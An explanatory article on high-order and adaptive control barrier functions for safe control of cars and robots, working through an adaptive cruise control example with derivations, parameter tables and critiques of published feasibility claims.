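# High-order and adaptive control barrier functions in the work of Wei Xiao and Calin Belta

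## How a barrier function keeps a system safe

A control barrier function (CBF) is a tool from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems such as cars and robots. It converts a requirement on the system's state, such as a car staying at least 10 metres behind the car in front, into a requirement on the control input, the quantity the controller sets (for the car, how hard to brake or accelerate). A computer can check the converted requirement many times a second, and as long as the controller meets it, the system stays within its safe states. The basic method works only if the control input directly affects the rate of change of the protected quantity. The car example doesn't meet this condition, because braking affects the distance only through the speed.

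Wei Xiao and Calin Belta closed this gap at Boston University with the high-order control barrier function (HOCBF). Xiao earned his doctorate there in 2021 under Belta and Christos Cassandras, spent the next four years as a postdoc at MIT, and has been an assistant professor of robotics engineering at Worcester Polytechnic Institute since August 2025. Belta now holds an endowed chair at Maryland, according to the University of Maryland's *Faculty Directory*. Cassandras is still at Boston University, where he headed the Division of Systems Engineering from 2008 until 2026.

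The core of the work is in three papers. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) introduced the HOCBF at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control. *High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao and Belta, 2022) developed it in full in IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao, Belta and Cassandras, 2022), in the same journal, let the barrier's parameters change over time to cope with noise and with brakes that lose their grip. All three papers include tests on adaptive cruise control, which is where the running example comes from.

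### The safe set and the barrier condition

The method applies to control-affine systems, whose state x changes as

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here f(x) describes how the system changes without control, and g(x)u is the effect of the control input u. Both f and g may be nonlinear in x, but u enters only linearly. The control is limited to u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max.

In the cruise-control example, the state is the car's speed v and the gap z to the car ahead, which drives at a constant 13.89 m/s (50 km/h). The control u is the acceleration, so v̇ = u and ż = 13.89 − v. The brakes and engine can each produce at most 0.4g, or 3.92 m/s². The driver has set a desired speed of 24 m/s, and the gap must never fall below 10 m. The published simulations start at 20 m/s with a gap of 100 m, but the running example starts once the car has reached 24 m/s and is closing the gap at 10.11 m/s. The running example leaves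 out drag, as the 2022 HOCBF article does. With the coefficients in the 2019 paper, drag at this speed is about 0.16 m/s², or 4% of the braking limit.

A function b(x) represents the safety requirement and is non-negative exactly when the requirement holds. For the gap, b = z − 10. The safe set C contains every state with b(x) ≥ 0. Here, a system is safe if C is forward invariant, which means that the system never leaves C if it starts there.

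How can one tell that a set is forward invariant without following every possible trajectory? Panja (2024), in *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions*, traces the answer to Nagumo, who gave a necessary and sufficient condition in the 1940s: at the boundary of the set, where b = 0, b must not be decreasing. As a recipe for a controller this is awkward. It allows anything at all until the margin has gone, and then demands that the decrease stop on the spot. The barrier condition instead limits the rate of decrease everywhere in the safe set, and tightens the limit as the boundary comes nearer:

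db/dt ≥ −α(b).

The function α belongs to class K, which means it is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero. If α(b) = b, with the margin b in metres and time in seconds, the condition lets a margin of 90 m shrink at up to 90 m/s, which is faster than ordinary cars travel. At 5 m the limit is 5 m/s, and at zero the margin cannot shrink.

Everything else rests on the lemma that if b starts non-negative and this inequality holds throughout an interval, then b stays non-negative throughout it. For a linear α(b) = kb, multiplying db/dt + kb ≥ 0 by e^(kt) makes the left-hand side the derivative of e^(kt)·b. That product therefore never decreases, so b(t) ≥ b(0)e^(−kt) ≥ 0. For a general α, the proof compares b with the curve y that starts at the same value and falls as fast as the condition permits, dy/dt = −α(y). At any given value, b falls no faster than y, so b never drops below y.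 The curve y cannot cross zero, because its rate of change there is −α(0) = 0. In the journal version, Xiao and Belta also require α to be Lipschitz, which roughly means that its slope is bounded. This keeps y from reaching zero in finite time if it starts above zero.

(Readers who go back to the 2019 preprint will find the lemma without its minus sign, as db/dt ≥ α(b). This is a misprint. It would forbid the margin ever to shrink, and the definition of a barrier function a few lines later has the correct form.)

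So far there is no control in the condition. To bring it in, expand db/dt by the chain rule. The barrier condition becomes

∇b(x)·f(x) + ∇b(x)·g(x)u + α(b(x)) ≥ 0,

where ∇b is the gradient of b. (Xiao and Belta write the first two terms with Lie derivatives, as L_f b and L_g b u.) The function b is a CBF if, for some class K function α, every state in C has at least one allowed control u that satisfies this inequality. Any Lipschitz continuous controller that satisfies it at all times then makes C forward invariant, by the lemma.

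The condition works as intended for the car's top speed, which is 30 m/s in the simulations. If b = 30 − v, then db/dt = −u, and with α(b) = b the condition becomes u ≤ 30 − v. At 24 m/s the car may accelerate at up to 6 m/s², which is more than its engine can deliver, so the constraint has no effect. The limit falls to 2 m/s² at 28 m/s and to zero at 30 m/s. Since u = 0 is always allowed, b is a CBF.

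### A quadratic program at every time step

A safety condition limits which controls are allowed but does not choose among them, so a car could satisfy a speed limit by braking to a standstill. To drive the system toward a target, the method adds a control Lyapunov function (CLF), a function V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and requires V to shrink at a minimum rate, dV/dt ≤ −cV. For a desired speed of 24 m/s, the natural choice is V = (v − 24)². The CLF condition closely resembles the barrier condition, and Ames, Xu, Grizzle and colleagues (2017), in *Control barrier function based quadratic programs for safety critical systems*, attribute the popularity of barrier functions partly to this similarity.

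With the speed limit as its only safety constraint, the controller's problem at each moment is to choose u and a slack variable δ that minimize

u² + wδ²

subject to

- u ≤ 30 − v (the CBF constraint),
- −3.92 ≤ u ≤ 3.92 (the control bounds),
- 2(v − 24)u + c(v − 24)² ≤ δ (the CLF constraint, relaxed by δ).

The controller measures v before solving for u and δ, so v is a constant and all the constraints are linear in these two unknowns. If the dynamics were not control-affine, u would enter the constraints nonlinearly. Since the cost is quadratic, the problem is a quadratic program (QP), which standard software solves very fast. The controller applies the resulting u for one time step, 0.1 s in the simulations, then measures the state again and solves the next program. Xiao and Belta report less than 0.01 s per program on a desktop processor for their robot example.

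The slack δ keeps the program solvable when the car cannot accelerate hard enough to meet the CLF constraint. With the 2019 parameters, c = 10 and w = 1, and a starting speed of 20 m/s, that constraint is −8u + 160 ≤ δ. Without slack, the car would have to accelerate at 20 m/s² or more, five times what the engine can give, so the program would have no solution even on an empty road. With slack, the solution is full acceleration, u = 3.92, and a δ of about 129. Xiao and Belta acknowledge that the car may then, in principle, never reach its target. Reaching the target late is tolerable, so the CLF constraint can be relaxed, but the safety constraint has no slack.

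A QP is infeasible when no control satisfies all its hard constraints at once. For example, with a single control input, if the safety constraint requires u ≤ −5 but the brakes can deliver only −3.92, no value of u satisfies both. The solver then returns no control, and the invariance theorem no longer applies because it assumes a controller that satisfies the constraint. By definition, this cannot happen with a single CBF under the control bounds for which it is a CBF. But showing that a function is a CBF requires finding an α that works at every state in C, and in practice engineers tend to pick a convenient α and try it. Xiao and Belta therefore call the function a "candidate" CBF until α has been specified. Several safety constraints can also conflict even if each alone would leave the QP feasible.

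The program optimizes one step at a time, which makes infeasibility more likely because a control chosen now may leave no feasible control two seconds later. Model predictive control, the main alternative, plans over a longer horizon. Xiao and Belta concede that its optimization is more likely to be feasible, though it is in general a nonlinear program and harder to solve. In *Learning for feasible and safe control with control barrier functions*, a tutorial published in July 2026, Xiao, Belta and Cassandras still call feasibility "a challenging problem" for the barrier function method.

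### Where the control goes missing

Now add the constraint that matters most, the gap to the car ahead. With b = z − 10, one differentiation gives

db/dt = 13.89 − v.

The derivative of b is 13.89 − v, which does not contain the control u. With α(b) = b, the barrier condition becomes 13.89 − v + b ≥ 0, so at 24 m/s it requires b ≥ 10.11. If the margin b is larger than that, the condition holds for any u, even full throttle. If it is smaller, no amount of braking can satisfy the condition at that instant. The constraint is therefore useless in the QP, because it cannot help the QP choose between values of u.

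By then it is also too late to brake safely. Slowing from 24 to 13.89 m/s at 3.92 m/s² takes about 2.6 s, during which the gap to the car ahead shrinks by 10.11²/(2 × 3.92), or about 13 m. If the car starts to brake when the margin is 10.11 m, the gap falls from 20.1 m to roughly 7 m, less than the required 10 m.

The 13 m margin also separates two meanings of "infeasible". At 24 m/s with a margin below 13 m, no control law can meet the safety requirement with the available brakes, and Xiao and colleagues call such a problem "intrinsically" infeasible. Above 13 m, a safe control exists. If the QP is still infeasible, the cause is the designer's choice of constraint, and a better one may make the QP feasible.

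Differentiate once more and the control turns up:

d²b/dt² = −dv/dt = −u.

Braking, with u negative, makes the second derivative positive, so b curves upward. The relative degree of b is the number of times it must be differentiated before the control appears. The top-speed constraint has relative degree one and the gap constraint has relative degree two. Xiao, Cassandras and Belta (2023) state formally in *High Order Control Barrier Functions*, a chapter of their textbook, that an ordinary CBF can yield a safe controller only for relative degree one. This usually excludes requirements on position, because motors and brakes produce forces, forces change velocities, and velocities change positions, which makes the relative degree at least two. Xiao and Belta's second test case, a wheeled robot that must steer around a round obstacle, also has relative degree two.

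Others had worked on the problem before 2019. For cruise control, one can build the minimum braking distance into the safety requirement, which in effect requires b ≥ (v − 13.89)²/(2 × 3.92) whenever the car is closing in. The speed now appears in the requirement, so differentiating once is enough. Xiao and Belta object that this produces another complicated constraint, and that with nonlinear dynamics the braking distance may itself need approximating. In 2015, Hsu, Xu and Ames proposed a backstepping approach, which treats the system as a chain and works back along it to the control, and they showed that it works for relative degree two. The first method that works for any relative degree was the exponential CBF of Nguyen and Sreenath in 2016. It treats b and its successive derivatives as the state of a linear system and chooses its feedback gains by pole placement, a standard technique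 of linear control, so that b can approach zero no faster than a decaying exponential. In the terms used here, every α in it is a straight line through the origin, a restriction that the HOCBF removes.

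## The high-order construction and its fixed parameters

Xiao and Belta treat the left-hand side of the gap's barrier condition, 13.89 − v + α(b), as a second safety function. By the lemma, b stays non-negative as long as the controller keeps this second function non-negative. The second function's derivative contains the acceleration, so the controller can act on it.

### A chain of functions

For relative degree m, the same step is repeated m times. Start from ψ₀ = b and define

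ψᵢ = dψᵢ₋₁/dt + αᵢ(ψᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, m,

where every αᵢ is a differentiable class K function. The control appears only in the last function, ψₘ, and it appears there linearly, so ψₘ ≥ 0 can serve as a constraint in the QP. The earlier functions define sets: Cᵢ contains the states with ψᵢ₋₁ ≥ 0. C₁ is therefore the original safe set, and C₂ contains the states in which b is falling no faster than α₁(b) permits. The function b is an HOCBF if, for some choice of α₁, …, αₘ, every state in the intersection of C₁, …, Cₘ has an allowed control that makes ψₘ ≥ 0.

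The theorem is that if the system starts in this intersection, any Lipschitz continuous controller that keeps ψₘ ≥ 0 also keeps the system in the intersection. The proof works back from ψₘ to b. By definition, ψₘ ≥ 0 means that dψₘ₋₁/dt ≥ −αₘ(ψₘ₋₁). Since ψₘ₋₁ starts non-negative, the lemma keeps it non-negative. The condition ψₘ₋₁ ≥ 0 is in turn a barrier condition on ψₘ₋₂, so the lemma applies again. After m applications, we find that ψ₀, which is b, also stays non-negative.

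Each function in the construction must start non-negative, so the theorem guarantees invariance only for the intersection of the sets, not for the whole safe set. Gessow, Ong and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions*. In the cruise example, suppose α₁(b) = b. A car travelling at 24 m/s with a gap of 15 m has a margin of 5 m, so it satisfies the safety requirement at that instant. But ψ₁ = −10.11 + 5 = −5.11 is negative, so the car is outside C₂ and the theorem does not guarantee that it will stay safe.

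A steeper α₁ would bring this car into C₂. Xiao and Belta note that if b is positive at the start, some choice of class K functions always puts the starting state in the intersection. This can fail on the boundary, where b = 0. If b is also falling there, then ψ₁ = db/dt + α₁(0) = db/dt, which is negative whatever α₁ is. Likewise, if b and db/dt are both zero and dψ₁/dt is negative, then ψ₂ is negative whatever α₂ is. The construction also does not cover a start with b < 0. Being in the intersection does not shorten the car's braking distance either. At 24 m/s, 5 m is still far short of the 13 m it needs.

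Linear functions αᵢ(ψ) = kᵢψ give back the exponential CBF, with the factors kᵢ as its rates of decay.

### How hard the car must brake

Let α₁ and α₂ both be linear with the same factor p, as in one of Xiao and Belta's 2019 test cases. Then

ψ₁ = db/dt + pb,

ψ₂ = d²b/dt² + 2p(db/dt) + p²b.

Since d²b/dt² = −u, the constraint ψ₂ ≥ 0 becomes

u ≤ 2p(db/dt) + p²b.

Write w for the closing speed at the moment the constraint begins to act, so that db/dt = −w. A car cruising at its desired speed has u = 0, and the constraint leaves it alone until p²b = 2pw, that is, until b = 2w/p. From then on the car would like to go faster than the constraint permits, so the QP holds it at the limit, ψ₂ = 0. This is a linear differential equation. With t counted from the moment the constraint begins to act, its solution is

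b(t) = (2w/p + wt)e^(−pt), u(t) = −p²wt·e^(−pt).

The braking rises from zero, peaks at pw/e after 1/p seconds, and then fades, while the margin shrinks toward zero without reaching it. For w = 10.11 m/s, p = 1 requires at most 3.72 m/s², just within the limit of 3.92. With p = 1.5, the peak would be 5.58 m/s², and the QP becomes infeasible before the braking reaches it.

The failure at p = 1.5 shows that a QP can become infeasible with little warning. The constraint becomes active at a margin of 13.5 m, slightly more than the 13 m that full braking needs, so the car could still be saved. But the constraint requires only gentle braking at first, and about a quarter of a second later it requires more than the brakes can deliver. By then the margin is 11.0 m and full braking needs 11.6 m, so the bad choice of p has made a solvable problem intrinsically infeasible.

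### Penalties and their price

The factor p is what Xiao and Belta call a penalty. In general they replace αᵢ with pᵢαᵢ, and smaller penalties make the constraint act earlier and more gently. For the car at 24 m/s, the formulas above give:

| Penalty p | Margin at which the constraint begins to act | Peak braking | Smallest margin inside C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 202 m | 0.37 m/s² | 101 m |
| 0.38 | 53 m | 1.41 m/s² | 26.6 m |
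| 1 | 20.2 m | 3.72 m/s² | 10.1 m |
| 1.5 | 13.5 m | 5.58 m/s² (limit 3.92) | 6.7 m |

The last column shows the drawback of a small p. C₂ requires b ≥ w/p, so the set shrinks as p decreases. A car at 24 m/s with a margin of 90 m is outside C₂ if p = 0.1, although it has plenty of room to brake.

Xiao and Belta give a theorem on when small penalties remove the conflict between the safety constraint and the control bounds. If the m-th derivative of b is written as F(x) + G(x)u, the safety constraint with all penalties at zero reduces to F + Gu ≥ 0. The theorem assumes that the largest value of −Gu, over all states and allowed controls, is no greater than the smallest value of F. Every allowed control then satisfies the reduced constraint, and sufficiently small penalties remove the conflict for every starting state in the intersection. The car does not meet this assumption, because its F is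 zero and −Gu can be as large as 3.92. A corollary covers the car, since it requires only that F is never negative and that u = 0 is allowed.

In the proofs, the penalties are exactly zero, so C₂ contains only states in which the car is not closing in on the one ahead. It is more useful to know which positive values of p work. On the edge of C₂, where ψ₁ = 0, the constraint requires braking at pw, the most it requires anywhere in the intersection at that closing speed. The brakes can manage this at all speeds up to 24 m/s only if p is at most 0.388, so p = 1 does not, strictly, make b an HOCBF under these control bounds. It works in the simulations because a car that approaches from far away never reaches the states where the constraint requires more braking than is available. This is true of those particular trajectories and does not follow from the theorem.

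In practice, the designer finds the penalties by trial and error. If the QP becomes infeasible during a simulated run, the designer restarts it and tries random penalties that keep the starting state in the intersection. If that fails, the designer lowers p₁, which has the most effect because it appears in every later function. But lowering p₁ also shrinks C₂, so the designer may have to lower p₂ instead.

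The shape of the class K functions matters too. The 2019 paper compares three forms on the car:

- With a linear α₁ and a square-root α₂, and p = 1, the constraint acts from the start and the car never reaches its desired speed. Raising p to 2 cures this.
- With two linear functions and p = 1, the car is within about 4 cm of the minimum gap after 15 s.
- With two quadratic functions, p has to come down to 0.02 to respect the braking limit, and the car still has 15.7 m to spare after 15 s.

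### Searching over powers as well

If the penalty method fails, Xiao and Belta use the parameterization method, which sets αᵢ(ψ) = pᵢψ^qᵢ and searches over the powers qᵢ ≥ 1 as well as the penalties pᵢ. The search aims both to keep the problem feasible and to make the constraint begin to act as late as possible. A robot in unknown surroundings detects an obstacle only when close to it, and by then a constraint that should have started acting earlier may be impossible to satisfy.

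Their test simulates a wheeled robot that controls its turning rate (up to 0.2 rad/s) and its acceleration (up to 0.5 m/s²). It drives at up to 2 m/s toward a destination behind a round obstacle with a radius of 6 m, and the constraint keeps it out of a 7 m circle around the obstacle's centre. For the worst case, in which the robot drives at full speed straight at the centre, they drew 2,000 random sets of parameters, simulated 30 s with each and improved them by gradient descent. The best set was p₁ = 0.7535, p₂ = 0.6664, q₁ = 1.0046 and q₂ = 1.0267. The powers q₁ and q₂ are both almost 1, so the result is nearly an exponential CBF, even though the search allowed other powers.

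Xiao and Belta report that with these parameters the constraint begins to act at b = 5.4 m². This cannot be right for a head-on approach at 2 m/s, because the robot would then be less than 0.4 m from the circle and it needs 4 m to stop. Substituting the parameters into the constraint gives b of about 127 m², or 6.3 m from the circle.

The same parameters then kept the QP feasible for 14 other destinations, which changed the approach heading, for speeds from 1.8 to 2.5 m/s and for circles with radii from 2 to 9 m. In a last run, the robot had a sensor range of 7 m and no prior information about three obstacles in its way, and it reached four destinations in turn. These are single simulations of one kind of robot and one shape of obstacle, so they support the method but don't prove that the parameters work everywhere.

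The one exception occurred when the robot, the centre of the obstacle and the destination were exactly in line. The robot then stopped safely in front of the obstacle and never reached the destination. Moving the destination sideways by a ten-millionth of a metre was enough to make the robot go round the obstacle, and Xiao and Belta used that offset in the search. The robot gets stuck because of symmetry: when it points straight at the centre, turning has no effect on the second derivative of b, so it can satisfy the safety constraint only by braking, and the heading error in the CLF is zero.

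### States where the control has no effect

When the robot is in line with the obstacle, the coefficient of one control is zero, but braking still works. A system with only one control has no other input to use if its coefficient is zero, and a relative degree of two does not guarantee that the coefficient of u is non-zero at every state.

Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Rectified Control Barrier Functions for High-Order Safety Constraints*, show the problem with a double integrator, a point whose acceleration is the control. The point has to stay between −1 and 1, so take b = 1 − x². Then, with v for the velocity,

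db/dt = −2xv, d²b/dt² = −2v² − 2xu.

At x = 0, ψ₁ = α₁(1) and the control drops out of the constraint, which becomes 2v² ≤ α₂(α₁(1)). The right-hand side is fixed, so above a certain speed no control satisfies the constraint. If α₁ and α₂ both double their argument, that speed is √2, or about 1.41. Yet at x = 0 the point is in the middle of its range, and it is inside C₁ and C₂ at any speed.

Just before the middle, at x = −0.01 and v = 1.5, the constraint requires an acceleration of at least 19 in the direction the point is already moving. This minimum grows without limit as x approaches zero. In the same paper's aircraft example, which limits the pitch angle in the same way, the HOCBF controller has no solution after about 10.9 s.

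This is consistent with Xiao and Belta's theorem. Their definition requires an allowed control at every state in the intersection, so 1 − x² is not an HOCBF for this system. A designer who only counts derivatives and finds a relative degree of two could miss this. In one dimension, the designer can instead use two constraints, 1 − x ≥ 0 and 1 + x ≥ 0, in which the coefficient of u is never zero. This does not work for a disc in the plane, which has no finite set of straight sides. *High-order Barrier Functions* (Tan, Shaw Cortez and Dimarogonas, 2021) uses the disc as its example.

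Tan and colleagues fix this by flattening b where it is large. They replace it with h = χ(b/ξ), where χ rises from χ(0) = 0 to χ(1) = 1 and stays constant after that. Wherever b ≥ ξ, all derivatives of h are zero and any control satisfies the constraint. This works if all the troublesome states lie in that flat region, away from the boundary. They also define the class K functions for negative arguments, so that if the protected set is closed and bounded, a system that a disturbance has pushed slightly out of it converges back toward it.

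The rectified CBF of Ong and colleagues leaves b alone while ψ₁ ≥ 0 and subtracts a correction only when ψ₁ is negative:

h = b − max(0, −γ(ψ₁)),

where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0, such as γ(s) = s|s|. In the middle of the range ψ₁ is positive, so h = b and the point may coast through. The result is an ordinary CBF, so existing results on stability and robustness carry over to it. The paper acknowledges that poor tuning can lead to large control inputs.

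A newer repair makes a factor ω ≥ 0 on the last class K function a decision variable of the QP, together with the control. *Optimal Decay Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that a fixed function fails because, where the input cannot affect the derivative, the required decay can be arbitrarily large for the same value of the safety function. Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* that, with a free ω, the coefficient of u has to be non-zero only where ψ₁ = 0. For the double integrator, this coefficient vanishes only at x = 0, where ψ₁ is positive. There, at a speed of 1.5, ω = 1.125 is enough. Gessow and colleagues extend this repair to safety requirements on matrices, such as keeping a robot's position estimate well determined.

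The proofs for these repairs assume unlimited control. If braking is limited, leaving ω free can only postpone a conflict. When ψ₁ reaches zero, the term that ω multiplies vanishes, so the car in the running example must brake at pw regardless of ω.

### Between time steps

The invariance theorem requires the constraint to hold at every instant, but the QP controller enforces it only at the start of each time step. Xiao and Belta acknowledge that the system might therefore leave the protected set between steps.

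In the cruise example, the delay also forces the car to brake harder. Suppose that p = 1 and the constraint is just about to become active when the controller solves its QP. The car coasts for another 0.1 s and loses 1 m of margin. Stepping through the motion gives a peak deceleration of 3.85 m/s² instead of 3.72, still within the limit. On a slower computer that needed a step of 0.2 s, the peak would be 4.01 m/s² and the QP would become infeasible, even though the same penalty passes the continuous-time calculation.

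Xiao and Belta point to two remedies from other work, a constraint that accounts for motion within a step and a self-triggered controller that computes when to solve the next program. Ong and colleagues add that sampled controllers can chatter (switch rapidly between very different inputs) where the coefficient of u vanishes, even if the continuous-time controller is well behaved.

*TTCBF* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) builds the time step into the condition. Its truncated Taylor CBF predicts b at m steps ahead using a Taylor series that stops at the m-th derivative, where the control appears. The condition requires the predicted value to be at least b − α(b), with α(b) ≤ b. If the prediction is right and b is non-negative for the first m steps, b stays non-negative at every later step. This guarantee covers only the sampling instants and needs a lower bound on the terms the series leaves out.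 Xu and Alrifaee estimate this bound from the change since the previous step.

The attraction is that there is one class K function to tune whatever the relative degree. For the car, with steps of 0.1 s, α(b) = λb and the omitted terms ignored, the condition is

u ≤ 50λb − 10w,

where w is now the current closing speed. For λ up to 0.5 this is an HOCBF constraint with two linear functions whose factors add up to 10, so the time step has fixed one of the two parameters.

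Xu and Alrifaee tested the method on three masses joined by springs, a system of relative degree six, in which a force on the first mass has to keep the third from passing 3.5 m. A controller without the safety constraint overshot to 4.0 m, while their controller reached the limit without crossing it. They write that the method's weakness is that the time step and the relative degree together set the weight of the control in the condition. In the spring test, with steps of 0.01 s, the sixth derivative is multiplied by about 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

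## Adapting the barrier to changing control limits and noise

Suppose the road in the running example turns slippery and the car can brake at no more than 0.2g, or 1.96 m/s², half its dry limit. With a fixed penalty p, the constraint requires peak braking of pw/e, where w = 10.11 m/s is the closing speed, so p can be at most about 0.53. With p = 1, the constraint begins to act at a margin of 20.2 m, and a quarter of a second later, at 17.7 m, it requires more braking than the tyres can deliver.

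If the designer chose p = 0.5 for all roads, the car would start braking at a margin of 40 m on dry roads too, where it needs 13 m, and this choice would still fail on even more slippery roads. Xiao and colleagues instead let the barrier change while the car drives. Their parameter-adaptive CBF (PACBF) varies the penalties, and their relaxation-adaptive CBF (RACBF) varies the safety margin.

### Penalties that vary in time

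The PACBF replaces each constant penalty pᵢ with a function of time pᵢ(t). For relative degree two,

ψ₁ = db/dt + p₁(t)α₁(b),

ψ₂ = dψ₁/dt + p₂(t)α₂(ψ₁).

The derivative of ψ₁ now contains the derivative of p₁, so p₁ must not jump. Xiao and colleagues therefore treat p₁ as the state of an artificial system with its own input, dp₁/dt = ν₁, which they call the auxiliary dynamics. The QP solves for ν₁ together with u. The derivative of p₂ appears nowhere, so the QP can solve for p₂ directly.

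With linear α₁ and α₂, the constraint ψ₂ ≥ 0 for the car becomes

u ≤ bν₁ + (p₁ + p₂)(db/dt) + p₁p₂b.

If ν₁ = 0 and both penalties equal p, this is the fixed constraint. The new term is bν₁. When the QP raises p₁, ν₁ is positive and the limit on u loosens. For example, if the margin b is 16 m and the other terms require braking at 2.7 m/s², a car that can brake at only 1.96 m/s² satisfies the constraint once ν₁ is about 0.05.

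The penalty p₁ must stay non-negative, so it gets a barrier condition of its own, ν₁ + p₁ ≥ 0. This limits how fast p₁ can fall but not how fast it can rise. A CLF then pulls p₁ toward a small target value p₁*:

2(p₁ − p₁*)ν₁ + ε(p₁ − p₁*)² ≤ δ₁,

where ε sets the speed and δ₁ is a slack variable. The cost of the QP includes δ₁², (p₂ − p₂*)² and ν₁ itself. Xiao and colleagues avoid ν₁² because it would hold ν₁ near zero and could leave p₁ stuck at a high value. They also put no upper bound on ν₁, since that would give back some of the feasibility the method is meant to gain.

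For relative degree m, the construction differentiates each penalty pᵢ (m − i) times, so each of the first m − 1 penalties needs its own chain of auxiliary states and its own HOCBF. With q controls, the QP has q + 2m − 1 unknowns: the q controls, m − 1 auxiliary inputs, m − 1 slacks and the last penalty.

The safety proof works back from ψₘ to b as before. For a linear α₁, ψ₁ ≥ 0 means that db/dt ≥ −p₁(t)b, and the exponential argument from the constant case gives

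b(t) ≥ b(0)·exp(−∫p₁ dt),

with the integral running from 0 to t. The margin therefore stays positive as long as this integral is finite. With a constant penalty it always is, but here the QP may raise p₁ as fast as it likes.

### A margin that varies in time

The RACBF leaves the penalties constant and starts the chain from ψ₀ = b − r(t), with r ≥ 0. If the controller keeps ψ₀ non-negative, then b ≥ r ≥ 0. The construction differentiates r as often as b, so for the car the auxiliary dynamics are d²r/dt² = ν, and with two linear class K functions the constraint is

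u ≤ −ν + 2p(db/dt − dr/dt) + p²(b − r).

Here a negative ν loosens the limit on u by making the reserve r shrink. But r must stay non-negative, and its HOCBF requires ν ≥ −2(dr/dt) − r if its class K functions are linear with factor one. The QP can therefore release only as much reserve as the car has built up, whereas a PACBF has no such limit. For cruise control, Xiao and colleagues advise steering r to at least the minimum braking distance. To allow for noise, they keep r above a small positive value instead of zero.

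Holding a reserve makes the constraint act earlier, so the RACBF is more conservative. But it has fewer unknowns than the PACBF in these examples because it adds only one auxiliary input and one slack, whatever the relative degree. With q controls, that makes q + 2 unknowns. The car has three unknowns with the RACBF and four with the PACBF. The three masses joined by springs, with one control and relative degree six, would have three with the RACBF and twelve with the PACBF. Xiao and colleagues prefer the PACBF if there is enough computing power, and note that a designer can combine the two.

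### Slipping tyres and noisy motion

Their simulations include drag and use a quadratic α₁ and a linear α₂, with target penalties p₁* = 0.1 and p₂* = 1. If these penalties are fixed, the QP becomes infeasible even with a braking limit of 0.4g.

To simulate slipping tyres, Xiao and colleagues lowered the braking limit linearly from 0.37g to 0.2g after the safety constraint became active. The fixed HOCBF's QP became infeasible as the limit fell, while the PACBF and RACBF QPs stayed feasible. Each QP still took less than 0.01 s to solve. The PACBF made the vehicle brake too hard near the minimum gap, and they reduced this excess braking by changing the weights in the cost function.

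They also ran the PACBF with constant limits. With a limit of 0.4g, the penalty p₁ hardly changed and p₂ did not change. With a limit of 0.23g, the car braked at full force almost all the way to the minimum gap, and both penalties rose steeply. So small penalties help before the constraint begins to act, but raising them can be better afterwards.

Xiao and colleagues report that the car would violate the minimum gap if its braking limit fell below 0.23g. The target penalty explains this figure. Without drag, the constraint with these settings begins to act at a margin of 24.4 m, and full braking at 0.23g takes 22.7 m, leaving only 1.7 m to spare. In an earlier version of the work, *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020), Xiao, Belta and Cassandras lowered the target p₁* to 0.02 and could then reduce the braking limit to 0.155g. The same calculation gives 34.8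 m for the start of the constraint and 33.6 m for full braking. The target that the designer sets in advance therefore affects how slippery a road the car can handle.

For the noise tests, Xiao and colleagues set the braking limit to 0.23g and added random disturbances of up to 2 m/s to the speed at which the gap changes and up to 0.45 m/s² to the acceleration. Because the constraint depends on the state, noise in the state can make the constraint conflict with the braking limit. This happened with the fixed HOCBF, and the car violated the minimum gap. With the PACBF, the QP stayed feasible and b stayed non-negative.

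Noise pushed ψ₁ below zero for short periods, so the system left C₂, which the theorem rules out for the noise-free model. The system returned because α₂ is linear and also works for negative arguments. If ψ₁ < 0, the constraint requires dψ₁/dt ≥ −p₂ψ₁, which is positive. In a test with twice the noise, the PACBF and the RACBF both kept the gap, and the RACBF began braking earlier. The theorems do not include the noise, so the evidence for safety under noise is a few simulated runs. Xiao and colleagues suggest that adding known noise bounds to the constraint could give a guarantee.

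### Does the existence of a safe control mean the QP will find it?

Xiao and colleagues prove that, if b is positive at the start, satisfying the PACBF constraint is necessary and sufficient for b to stay positive. A fixed HOCBF constraint is only sufficient, because it also forbids some safe driving, such as braking late and hard. Necessity holds because b > 0 implies α₁(b) > 0, so for any value of db/dt, a large enough p₁ makes ψ₁ positive. The same argument gives p₂ and the later penalties.

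If the car brakes at a constant rate a and its smallest margin is s, then with α₁(b) = b the penalty p₁ must be at least √(a/(2s)). At 0.2g, this is about 1 for s = 1 m and about 10 for s = 1 cm. No finite penalty works if the margin reaches zero, so the theorem excludes b = 0.

These penalties come from a complete safe trajectory, but the QP has to set ν₁ and p₂ without information about the rest of it. In the 2020 preprint, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that, because they must be differentiable, solving the QPs usually does not guarantee finding suitable penalties. The 2022 article has the same theorem without this caveat.

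The preprint's claim is that the PACBF improves feasibility. In 2022, Xiao and colleagues make the stronger claim that the QP is guaranteed to be feasible if the constraint becomes active while a safe control law still exists. On the slippery road, full braking takes 10.11²/(2 × 1.96), or 26 m. With both target penalties at 1, the constraint becomes active 20.2 m before the 10 m limit, so the condition fails. Even with full braking from there, the car passes the limit while still closing at 4.8 m/s, and the gap falls to about 4 m.

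The QP can stay feasible while this happens. As long as b is positive, a large enough ν₁ satisfies the constraint for any u, including full throttle. As b approaches zero, p₁ grows without bound, the integral in the safety proof diverges, and the proof no longer applies. A feasible QP is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a PACBF than for a fixed HOCBF, and one also has to check that the penalties stay bounded.

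Adaptation can help if the target penalties lie between 0.53 and 0.78. In that range, the fixed constraint eventually requires too much braking, but it begins to act at a margin of at least 26 m. Xiao and colleagues recommend a target no larger than the highest value for which full braking from when the constraint begins to act is still enough under the worst-case noise. For this road, that limit is 0.78.

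With a target of 0.75, the constraint begins to act at 27 m, one metre before full braking becomes necessary. If the QP keeps both penalties at 0.75 and the car brakes only as hard as the constraint requires, the braking starts gently and reaches its limit after half a second. By then the margin is 22.0 m and full braking needs 23.2 m, so the car can no longer stay safe, although a safe control law existed when the constraint began to act.

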